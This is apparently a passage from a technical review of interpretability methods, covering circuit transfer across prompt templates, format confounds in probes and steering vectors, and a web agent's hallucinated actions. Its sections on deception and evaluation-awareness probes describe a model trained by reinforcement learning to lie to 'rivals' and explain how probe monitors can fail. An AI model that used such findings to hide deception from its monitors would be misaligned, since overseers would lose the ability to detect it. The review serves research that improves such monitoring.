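To find out whether this happens within ordinary tasks, Rai and colleagues tested circuits on prompts from which they hadn't been extracted. They made 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity (two or three people), the syntax (active or passive) or the domain (names or single letters). Each variant had 600 prompts for extracting the circuit and 200 for testing it. For two variants i and j, the shortfall is

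shortfall from i to j = faithfulness of j's own circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j.

They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded a noise level estimated by resampling the test prompts. In all, they tested 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
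| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. Because 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, the totals mostly reflect that task. Circuits for sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated series, always transferred.

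The most striking failure occurred with the template unchanged. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for naming the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about that object but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Transfer got worse as the two positions got further apart. A researcher who compares a short list in one format with a long list in another could easily mistake this effect of position for an effect of format.

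The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret because the circuit that transfers may contain everything the other variant needs and more, or the model may use two mechanisms that partly overlap. Only the seven pairs that failed both ways are strong evidence of different mechanisms. Edge overlap would have been a poor way to find them, because the median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.54 for those that transferred both ways.

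Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before extracting any circuit. Their procedure records which edges matter for each prompt, compresses this to 20 numbers and sorts the prompts into clusters. It separated different tasks perfectly. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, clusters dominated by one variant held 100% of the indirect object prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity prompts, compared with 50% for random assignment. When they extracted a circuit from each cluster, different circuits clearly explained different variants in four of the seven pairs. Random groups produced a visible boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping, so the method finds only the clearest differences.

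### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case against inferring mechanisms from overlap in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They varied how common the words in a prompt were and kept everything else constant. Every prompt had 21 tokens: five words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again. The model had to continue with the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, or from all four in a control condition. They found one circuit for each combination of five Pythia models, five conditions and three independent sets of prompts per condition, for a total of 75.

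Their extraction method, ACDC, patches edges directly and removes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. The circuits differed considerably, as these averages show:

| | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, same band | 0.795 | 0.589 | 0.446 | 0.478 | 0.385 |
| Overlap, different bands | 0.763 | 0.557 | 0.430 | 0.465 | 0.366 |
| Accuracy gain on own band | 0.122 | 0.304 | 0.450 | 0.513 | 0.756 |
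| Accuracy gain on other bands | 0.099 | 0.282 | 0.434 | 0.485 | 0.733 |

In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by 0.366, and two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.385. Most of the difference came from extracting a circuit twice, and the band added very little, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence of specialisation. The choice of method had a similar effect, with circuits from ACDC and EAP-IG overlapping by between 0.28 and 0.60 on the same conditions.

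The accuracy gains test what the differing edges do. Bayat Makou and colleagues started from a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges that appeared in only one. Transfer efficiency is then

TE = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition.

If the edges did something specific to their band, TE would be well below 1. It was 0.81 in the smallest model and between 0.93 and 0.97 in the others. Edges that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

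The core alone was incomplete, reaching only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Yet in every model above 70M, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap, without any of the band-specific edges. So two different sets of edges could close much the same gap. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. When several routes through the model can do the same job, a method that prunes one edge at a time has to keep one and discard another, and a small difference in the prompts can change which one it keeps.

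They also copied the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands, which was easy because all prompts had the same layout. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and matching the bands made almost no difference.

"Interchangeable" needs some qualification. When the researchers tested whole circuits, those from the two rarer word bands in the 1.4B model reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but those from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on rarer words. The researchers attribute this imbalance to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the imbalance reversed in four of the five models. Transfer efficiency on this task was between 0.94 and 0.99.

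### Keeping edges or keeping components

The result of a transfer test also depends on which edges the researcher keeps clean when running a circuit. Suppose an attention head has edges to 50 later components, and the extraction method selects two of those edges. In edge-level evaluation, only those two carry the clean activation, and the other 48 carry the corrupted one. In source-level evaluation, all 50 carry the clean activation because the head belongs to the circuit.

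In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, the core's accuracy ranged across models from 0.12 to 0.62 when evaluated at edge level and from 0.51 to 0.99 at source level. The gap between the two levels was 0.85 in the 1.4B model. According to the paper, most circuit studies use source-level evaluation. This is a serious weakness when comparing templates, because edges that the extraction method never selected may make a circuit appear to transfer.

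The copying experiments varied word frequency, so they can't show that templates don't matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues changed the order of names, which alters the structure of the task, and didn't test whether their circuits transfer. The question of templates therefore remains open. The copying study's closest test of a new template removed the ten distractors from the prompt, in Pythia-160M. The circuit from these short prompts was 82.7% accurate on short prompts and 80.4% on standard ones. The circuit from standard prompts was 92.4% accurate on standard prompts and 88.9% on short ones. The overlap between the two circuits was 0.539. Shortening the prompt while keeping the same copying rule is a much milder change than adding a chat wrapper or using a new sentence structure.

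The tests can detect at least some separate mechanisms, since transfer collapsed in small models that the researchers had trained to answer by two different routes.

### Heads that instructions and examples share

Switching from an instruction to a list of examples changes a prompt more than most rewording does. "The capital city of Japan is" states the task in words, whereas "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" leaves the model to infer it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for parts of the model that work the same way in both formats. On one set of antonym questions, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B varied by a factor of four across prompts.

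Yang and colleagues converted the output of each attention head into scores for words in the vocabulary, a technique called the logit lens. Some heads, which they call lexical task heads, produced words that describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 25 in layer 16 produced "cities" for both of the Japan prompts, and "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker. A head qualifies if, in at least 10% of the prompts of a given style, at least one of its ten highest-scoring words is on a list of terms for the task.

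Across 17 simple tasks, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of these heads. That figure isn't comparable with the edge overlaps above because it counts whole heads, a coarser unit, and only those that met a fairly lenient criterion.

The patching experiment is better evidence. Yang and colleagues averaged the activations of the task heads over many prompts, so that the average would represent the task and not a particular answer. They scaled up the averages and patched them into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which the model had answered incorrectly. Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the activations came from instructions or from examples. Activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't have the same effect, even though the two tasks have some heads in common.

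The heads also help explain why one wording works better than another. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the shared heads, and more strongly, than prompts that led to errors. Adding examples to a prompt increased both, and in 14 of the 17 tasks the number of active heads or the strength of their output rose with accuracy. To test for a causal effect, the researchers replaced the heads' activations in failed prompts with scaled-up averages from successful ones. This corrected some of the failures and caused more of the later heads that retrieve facts to produce the right answer.

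Some failures came from a competing task. In the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the intended answer is the manufacturer, Dodge. But the Hwasong-6, a North Korean missile, fits "product and country" just as well, and the model answered "America". Ambiguous examples like this weakened the heads for the intended task and strengthened those for the competing one. Two prompts can therefore give different results because the same heads respond more or less strongly, even if the circuit is the same. A method that keeps only edges above a threshold could still return different circuits for them.

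Shared heads are only part of the explanation. Their effect ranged from about 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. The method also finds only heads whose output corresponds to recognisable words, and the tasks were simple enough to describe in a word or two.

An earlier study found less in common between prompting with instructions and prompting with examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from both kinds of prompt and compared them. A function vector combines the outputs of selected attention heads, and adding it to a model's activations can make the model perform a task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two kinds of prompt shared some of these heads, but other heads appeared only for instructions or only for examples. Using the two kinds of vector together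 brought additional benefits, which would be surprising if they carried the same information. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two prompting styles don't produce a common task representation, at least in this form, though their mechanisms partly overlap.

The two studies selected heads by different criteria, so their results don't contradict each other. Yang and colleagues chose heads that identify the task, while function vectors come from heads chosen for their effect on performance. A model could use the same heads to identify the task as "capital cities" and still use different heads for acting on an instruction and for generalising from examples.

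### Telling a different mechanism from a different sample

The evidence supports using a transfer test, with repeated extractions as the baseline. Suppose a circuit from plain completions and one from chat prompts have an overlap of 0.4. The researcher should first extract several circuits from each format, using fresh prompts each time. If circuits from the same format also overlap by about 0.4, the low overlap between formats is not evidence about the mechanism. Even a clear difference from this baseline shows only that the format affects which edges the method selects.

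The next step is to run each circuit on the other format's prompts and compare it with that format's own circuit, at edge level and with equal circuit sizes. This doesn't require a position map between the formats, because the ablated edges take their activations from a corrupted prompt in the same format as the clean one. However, most extraction methods keep or remove an edge at all positions together, so the test can't detect that two formats use the same edge at different places in the prompt.

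If both circuits transfer about as well as a fresh circuit from the same format would, they are probably two samples of one mechanism. If both do worse than that, different mechanisms are the better explanation. If only one transfers, the researcher can add the edges found in only one format to the edges common to both, and check whether the added edges also improve performance in the other format.

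The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured accuracy, whereas Rai and colleagues measured how much of the logit difference a circuit restored. A circuit that restores only 60% of the logit difference may still rank the right answer first, so it could do well on accuracy but poorly on the other measure. This may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results. Like the recovery score, faithfulness becomes erratic on prompts with a small gap between the clean and corrupted runs. For one agreement prompt, Wu and colleagues found that faithfulness differed from 1 by 0.267 for a circuit with 31 edges and by around 80 for a larger circuit. They recommend dividing the circuit's total effect over all prompts by the model's total effect, so that such prompts have little influence on the result.

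Rai and colleagues' study comes closest to the full test among those that varied the form of the task. Their noise level reflects the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to extract the circuits, so some of the 86 one-way results could come from unstable circuits. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better candidates for separate mechanisms. The two groups of agreement templates in GPT-2 small are also promising candidates, but the only published evidence on transfer between them is the senators and teachers examples.

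## How probes and steering vectors pick up the format

A probe or steering vector can work less well on a new template even if the model's circuit stays the same. Researchers obtain both by comparing activations from two groups of prompts, such as true and false statements. If the groups also differ in format, the direction that separates them partly reflects the format. Testing on more prompts with the same format difference won't reveal the problem.

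### How a format difference enters the direction

Suppose a researcher wants a probe that detects whether a prompt comes from a test. The positives are test questions in a benchmark's usual layout, and the negatives are ordinary requests in free text. Suppose also that each activation has two parts that simply add:

activation = concept part + format part.

Coming from a test moves the activation by 1 along a concept axis, and the benchmark layout moves it by 3 along a perpendicular format axis. The positives are then at (1, 3) and the negatives at (0, 0), so the difference in means is

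v = (1, 3) − (0, 0) = (1, 3).

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Between v and the concept axis it is 1/√(1² + 3²), or about 0.32, so v points mostly along the format axis. To score a prompt, the probe multiplies the matching coordinates of v and the activation and adds the results:

| Prompt | Activation | Score with v = (1, 3) | Score with v = (1, 0) |
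|---|---|---|---|
| Test question, benchmark layout | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| Ordinary request, benchmark layout | (0, 3) | 9 | 0 |
| Test question, free text | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary request, free text | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The probe is trained only on the first and last rows, which it separates perfectly. But it gives an ordinary request in benchmark layout a score of 9 and a test question in free text a score of 1.

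AUROC is a common measure for probes. It is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, so 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a fully reversed ranking. The AUROC is 0.75 over all four rows but 1 within each layout, because the layout raises both scores equally. Real prompts don't always fit one layout cleanly. For example, a free-text request with a numbered list might have a format coordinate of 0.5 and score 1.5, higher than the free-text test question.

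The remedy is to balance the formats across the labels. If a share p of the positives and a share q of the negatives use the benchmark layout, the difference in means is

v = (1, 3(p − q)).

When half of the positives and half of the negatives are in each layout, the format part cancels and v = (1, 0), which is the concept axis. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, v is (1, 0.6) and its cosine with the concept axis is 0.86. The format part cancels whenever each layout makes up the same share of the positives as of the negatives, even if one layout is more common overall.

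A steering vector computed from the unbalanced groups has the same flaw. Adding (1, 3) to an activation moves it three times as far along the format axis as along the concept axis. A researcher who tests the vector in the format that produced it can mistake an effect of the format for an effect of the concept.

### When the two parts don't add

Balancing works only if the concept moves the activation in the same way in every format. Suppose the concept moves it by (1, 0) in one format and by (0, 1) in another, where both axes now stand for the concept. The balanced average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each movement. If the concept instead moves the activation by (−1, 0) in the second format, the average is zero and balancing removes the concept along with the format.

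In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10 of that model, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" ranked negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost perfectly in reverse, scoring false ones above true ones. A probe that detects whether the city and country match would do this, because a negated statement is true when they don't match. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same kind of statement worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

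Poulis and colleagues also compared the bare statement with a template that put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. They trained a separate probe for each template, so true and false statements always had the same format, which ruled out the confound from the previous example. Even so, the two probes were almost perpendicular for simple facts, negations and pairs of facts.

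A probe can still work when the cosine is low, because several directions can separate the same activations. But when Poulis and colleagues applied the bare-statement probes to prompts with the question, performance fell sharply in some layers for simple facts and negations, and was consistently worse for statements that required counting cities. It fell less for arithmetic. The templates end in different tokens, a full stop and a colon, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a full stop in both. The results were similar in the layers where truth becomes readable.

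Probes trained under differently worded questions were closely aligned. Asking for a judgement at all seems to change the truth direction more than the wording of the question does. It also made the direction more uniform across tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on single-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simpler factual tasks when the prompts were bare statements, and 1.0 when they asked for a judgement. A result about "the truth direction" therefore needs to be reported with its template and layer.

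### Test questions and deception

The first example in this section resembles a real dispute over "evaluation awareness", the idea that a model represents the fact that someone is evaluating it. Some researchers have trained probes to separate benchmark prompts from ordinary ones and taken their success as evidence of this awareness. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) notes that benchmark prompts also share a layout and a genre. The study used a two-by-two set of prompts, along with rewritten prompts, to partly control for this difference. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured benchmark layout and failed to generalise across free-form prompts, whatever their style.

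This result weakens the evidence from such probes, but it doesn't show that models can't recognise a test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examines the method and leaves open whether evaluation awareness exists. Benchmark layout is also a clue that a prompt is a test, so a model could use it to infer that it is being tested. A probe trained only on the usual contrast can't distinguish a model that makes this inference from one that only represents the layout.

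Deception probes raise a similar problem with the system prompt, the instruction that a developer puts at the start of a chat. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of chats with identical replies. The system prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person in one chat and a deceptive person in the other. The researchers supplied the reply themselves, a statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and left out its last five tokens so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true.

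Identical replies remove one confound. But every positive has one system prompt and every negative has the other, so the probe can learn anything that distinguishes the two prompts. To find out which choices matter, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in different set-ups and scored them on separate deception datasets. They then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained:

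| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Which reply tokens to average | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These percentages depend on which options the experiment included. For instance, the researchers tried only three layers in Gemma, and a wider selection could have explained more. The 70.6% is also not purely an effect of format, because the prompts differed in meaning as well as wording. Many described a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or forgery.

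Natarajan and colleagues conclude that different kinds of deception need different probes. On a dataset in which models lie under pressure about facts they know, the default prompts gave an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance, while prompts about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. Across ten datasets, the default prompts averaged 0.689 and the best single pair, chosen on held-out examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best deception type separately for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose after seeing the results, so that figure is an upper limit for the method.

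The tiny share for token averaging comes from probes trained on short factual statements. The averaging rule can matter much more when replies differ in layout. Suppose markup tokens have a format part of 4 and other tokens have none. If 30 of the 40 tokens in a structured reply are markup, its average is 3, while a plain reply averages 0. Averaging only the last four tokens gives 0 for both replies if those tokens are ordinary words, but 4 for the structured reply if they are all markup. A probe's AUROC is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports which tokens were averaged in training and in testing.

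### Two labels that agree in the training data

A confound can also come from the task itself. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. On ally prompts, the true bit and the expected answer always match, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, so a probe trained on these prompts might track either.

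On rival prompts the two labels are opposites, so for any probe

AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

An AUROC near 0 for the truth is the same result as an AUROC near 1 for the expected answer. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to deceive rivals, in three separate runs. At the final layer, probes trained on ally prompts had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival prompts. Probes trained on both ally and rival prompts scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low AUROC is not evidence that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

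The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, including rival prompts labeled with the correct bit, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also states the bit, and the probes may be reading a stored copy of it. But the experiment shows that a linear probe could still recover the truth, and that a score below chance is weak evidence that a model has lost it.

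### Scoring a frozen probe beside refitted ones

A researcher can compare formats by training a separate probe for each one or by training a single probe and applying it unchanged to all of them. These methods measure different things, and Jayabahu found that they can give very different results.

The experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B with 15 versions of a system prompt that told it to deceive rivals. One version was the reference. For each of the other 14, Jayabahu trained a new probe on ally prompts and compared it with a frozen probe from the reference version. On rival prompts, the AUROC for the truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 with the new probes, but only from 0.875 to 1.000 with the frozen probe. The new probes' low scores suggest that some system prompts reverse the representation of truth, but the frozen probe's scores show no such reversal. In the most extreme case, the new probe scored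 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same activations, although both classified held-out ally prompts perfectly.

Refitting changes the measuring instrument along with the condition. In this game, the ally prompts leave open which label the probe follows, so a small change in the activations may tip it from one to the other. A frozen probe removes that source of variation, but it has a weakness of its own. It can fail because the model represents the same information along another direction, as the two truth templates suggest. Researchers should therefore report both scores:

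| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The information is readable along the same direction in both formats |
| Fails | Works | The direction has changed, or the frozen probe relied on the first format |
| Works | Fails | The refitted probe has learned a different property |
| Fails | Fails | The information may be missing, or a linear probe can't read it |

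If the reference format has the confound, the frozen probe will also use it in every other condition. Repeating the comparison with a second reference format can check for this, and takes little compute once the activations are saved.

A high AUROC in each format also doesn't guarantee that a probe will work as a monitor with a fixed threshold. In the test-question example, the scores were 10 and 9 in benchmark layout and 1 and 0 in free text. Each pair is in the right order, but a monitor that raises an alarm above 5 would flag everything in benchmark layout and nothing in free text. A fixed threshold therefore needs to be tested separately in each format.

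### Steering towards a meaning or a letter

A steering vector can work well in one answer format for more than one reason. In August 2026, Gao, Peng and colleagues tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by keeping a steering vector fixed and changing what the answer letters meant. Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer.

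They built their vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, reading the activations just before the answer. A vector from "taboo" to "expected" could therefore push the model towards the idea "expected" or simply towards the letter C. If A means "expected" in a new prompt, the first kind of vector should favour A and the second should still favour C. Gao and colleagues measured both effects in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, as changes in the gap between the answers' log-probabilities. They subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length:

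| Meaning of A / B / C | Shift towards the intended meaning | Shift towards the original letter |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 2.18 | 4.13 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 0.56 | 3.56 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 0.02 | 3.19 |
| expected / taboo / normal | −0.33 | 3.00 |
| normal / expected / taboo | −0.97 | 3.07 |

Tests in the original format can't distinguish between the two explanations. In all five new formats, the vectors steered the model toward the original letter more than toward the intended meaning, and in two of them they steered it away from that meaning.

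In these prompts, A was always the first option, so the vectors might have reflected the option's position rather than its letter. Gao and colleagues therefore varied the order of the options independently of the letters, and also replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, the vectors depended more on the identifier than on its position, though the effect was weaker with the new identifiers. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the option's meaning had a larger effect than the identifier.

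To find the part of the vector that favours a letter, the researchers then used gradients to identify the few directions in activation space that most change the letters' logits. The part of the vector along those directions made up 15.4% of its squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect. The other 84.6% produced 1.0%. In the test-question example, the format part was the larger part of the vector, but a small part can also dominate the result if the researcher measures only the output that it affects.

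Reading the activations earlier didn't solve the problem, because it also weakened the intended effect. When Gao and colleagues took the vector from the end of the scenario, before the question and the options, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale, and the shift towards the intended meaning fell from 0.017 to 0.007.

Balancing worked better. They built a vector under each of the six assignments of letters, averaged the six and scaled the result to the original length. This table gives the letter effect minus the meaning effect, averaged over all assignments, identifiers and orders that each model could follow:

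| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | −0.655 | 0.482 | 1.671 | 0.822 |
| Balanced vector | −2.964 | −0.170 | 0.171 | −0.862 |

With the balanced vector, the meaning had the larger effect in every model except Mistral, where the letter still had a slightly larger effect. In the original format, switching to the balanced vector lowered the gain from 4.624 to 1.255. But when the model had to answer with the words themselves, the switch raised the gain from 2.845 to 3.910, so a researcher who tested only in the original format would have rejected the better vector.

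The improvement with word answers may come partly from the scaling. Averaging the six vectors cancelled about a quarter of their length, so scaling the average back to their original length made what remained about a third stronger, and the gain rose by about the same proportion. That fits the additive account, in which balancing removes the letter part and leaves the meaning part unchanged. The test used the same six assignments that went into the vector, so it doesn't show how the vector would perform in a format left out of the balancing.

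The original letter doesn't always have a larger effect than the meaning. In a task on whether one sentence follows from another, the letter again had the larger effect overall, but in Qwen2.5-7B the meaning did. In a task that rates actions as bad, ok or good, the meaning had the larger effect under all five new assignments. That experiment used different layers and a different steering strength, so the task alone may not explain the difference.

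Gao and colleagues also tested how the steering vectors that Panickssery and colleagues had published for Llama 2 affected multiple-choice answers and free text. Three language models rated the free-text replies from 0 to 10. The refusal vector greatly increased the multiple-choice score but barely changed the rating of the replies, with an average effect of −0.13 (95% interval −0.54 to 0.18). For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the multiple-choice score fell by 0.48 while the rating of the replies rose by 1.11. Only the hallucination vector had a positive effect on both measures. A multiple-choice result can therefore overstate or understate a vector's effect on what the model writes.

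### Steering in a different writing task

According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that steering vectors often fail when the prompt changes, and that their effect varies widely between examples, sometimes reversing.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (July 2026), Subbiah, Hall and McKeown tested steering vectors on tasks other than the ones used to build them. They built vectors for 36 features of writing style, such as a formal tone, rhyme or emojis, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training replies answered short general questions, such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?", with instructions to use or avoid the feature. They tuned each vector's layer and strength on similar questions, then used the vectors while the models wrote 125 summaries and 100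 emails.

The effect of many vectors changed substantially. In both models, headings and the second person transferred poorly, while the style of a tweet became considerably stronger. More features weakened in summaries than in emails, perhaps because summaries are usually impersonal. Part of the change may come from the scoring, since one language model rated the short answers from 0 to 100 and another rated the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Subbiah and colleagues describe the results as dependent on both the task and the judge. But a change of scale can't easily explain why some features became stronger and others weaker.

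*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors built from seven types of prompt on 36 sets of two-option questions. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in clearly different directions, yet steered about equally well on average. The additive account allows for this. If the first coordinate is the concept and the second is the format, the vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but both move the activation by 1 along the concept axis. They will work equally well if the format part doesn't affect the measured answer. A low cosine between vectors from two formats therefore doesn't by itself show that their effects differ, but it is a reason to test them on each other's prompts.

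The study also found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences within the training pairs pointed in similar directions. Checking this agreement is useful, but it can't rule out a format confound. If all the positive examples have one format and all the negative examples have another, every pair contains the same format difference, which makes the directions agree more.

### A web agent with a reformatted list

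The examples so far use short questions and brief writing tasks. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a web agent, a language model that carries out tasks on websites, to find out why such agents try to use parts of a page that don't exist.

They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites. At each step, the model received a description of the page and a list of available actions in JSON. It had to choose an action from the list, and any other action counted as a hallucination. Across 300 episodes, 32.6% of the model's 2,071 actions were hallucinations. For instance, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's site, the model tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have. In many of the errors, the model similarly followed a sensible plan that the page didn't support.

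Changing individual components had little effect. The best of many combinations tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved that of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It turned 8.9% of hallucinations into valid actions, but also 2.4% of valid actions into hallucinations.

Probes were more successful. A probe at layer 18 predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.80 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Probes did even better at the start of the selector, the part of the action that identifies an element on the page, and were already strong there at layer 0. By then the model had written a short thought and the action type, so some of the signal may come from those recent tokens.

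Aghzal and colleagues then used the weights of the layer-17 probe at the start of the selector as a steering vector. To test it in another format, they replaced the JSON list with a numbered list in markdown, a plain-text layout, and applied the same vector at the same strengths:

| Strength | JSON: hallucinations fixed / valid actions broken | Numbered list: hallucinations fixed / valid actions broken |
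|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% / 0.0% | 19.4% / 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% / 3.1% | 41.9% / 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% / 7.0% | 58.1% / 7.0% |

In the new format, the share of hallucinations that the vector fixed at strength 40 fell by 27 percentage points, while the damage to valid actions stayed the same. Stronger steering didn't solve the problem, since a strength of 80 broke 96.9% of the valid actions even in JSON. The probes were also much worse at predicting hallucinations in the new format.

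The samples were probably small, because the percentages at strength 40 match 35 hallucinations out of 41 for JSON and 18 out of 31 for the numbered list. If those are the counts, a rough 95% interval for the drop runs from 7 to 48 points, so the drop is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Its cause is also unclear. The researchers changed the answer format along with the list, so the model no longer wrote its action in JSON and different text came before the selector. The vector may contain a JSON part that has no effect in the new format, or the model may represent hallucinations along a different direction there. Training a probe on valid and hallucinated actions from both formats could help distinguish these explanations. If the first is right, the probe's vector should work about equally well in both formats. The original vector still fixed more than half of the hallucinations,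 so much of what it captured carried over.

Activation patching had a different problem. Aghzal and colleagues examined cases where the model had invented a "Search" element. Adding noise to the action list lowered the probability of "Search" to 0.33, while adding noise to the task description left it at about 0.67. So the list matters, but this doesn't show which of its entries or properties leads to the error. Restoring the original activations raised the probability by up to 0.36, but the peak was in the last layer, where patching the predicting position restores the output by construction.

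A more precise test would need two nearly identical prompts, one leading to a valid action and the other to a hallucination. To create such pairs, Aghzal and colleagues took prompts with a valid answer and removed the chosen action from the list. Only 38% of the altered prompts produced a hallucination, and in the rest the model chose another valid action. Keeping only the 38% would give a selective sample, much like discarding prompts of unequal length. The pairs also diverged quickly. At the next step, the two runs chose the same action in only 28.1% of cases, and the pages they reached had a word overlap of 0.52. From then on, the two prompts described different pages, and most positions in one had no obvious counterpart in the other.

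## Ways to match positions between prompts of different shape

Prompts that differ as much as the web agent's may have no useful position map, but most prompts of different shape still share some parts, such as a question or a list of options. Some methods for matching source positions to target positions pair individual tokens, while others compare larger parts of the prompt.

The simplest way to match positions is to shift them by a constant. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) puts a learned prefix of m trained vectors in front of a prompt about a syllogism, so token i of the ordinary prompt corresponds to token i + m of the prefixed one. The prefix has no counterpart in the ordinary prompt, so the study never patches it. In one group of 24 cases, where the prefix often changed a Gemma model's answer, copying the activations at every prompt token from the ordinary run at one layer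 undid 78.6% of the change in the answer's score. Copying only those at the last token before the answer undid 1.2%, and copying only those at the syllogism's tokens did almost nothing.

The map was equally correct in all three tests. Restoring one token probably fails because later layers can still use the other tokens, which the prefix has altered. A perfect map therefore doesn't determine how many positions to patch.

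Shifting every position by a constant isn't enough for a chat wrapper, because the wrapper also adds tokens after the question, including the one from which the model predicts its answer.

### Giving the parts of a prompt names

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, match parts of a prompt by their role. They wanted to correct a weakness in automatic circuit extraction, which usually adds up an edge's scores over all token positions before ranking the edges. These invented scores for a 12-token prompt show what can go wrong:

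| Edge | Scores | Sum over positions | Largest single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 at one position, −10 at another | 0 | 10 |
| B | +10 at one position, 0 elsewhere | 10 | 10 |
| C | +1 at every position | 12 | 1 |

Ranking by the sum puts C first and A last, because A's two large effects cancel and C's small effects add up to more than B's single large effect.

Haklay and colleagues measured both problems on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They ranked the edges with and without cancellation across positions, and 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed. Switching between ranking by the total size of the scores and ranking by the largest score at any one position changed 17.5% of the top edges. When they changed only the sample of prompts, fewer than 4% differed.

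If all prompts have the same length and layout, the remedy is to score each edge separately at each position. For other prompts, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, an ordered list of named spans that together cover the whole prompt. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the span called "subject" contains "war". In another prompt it might contain "Black Plague", which takes more tokens. The procedure then has three steps:

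1. Label the spans in every prompt and use gradients to score the edges between token positions, including the edges through which attention moves information from one position to another.
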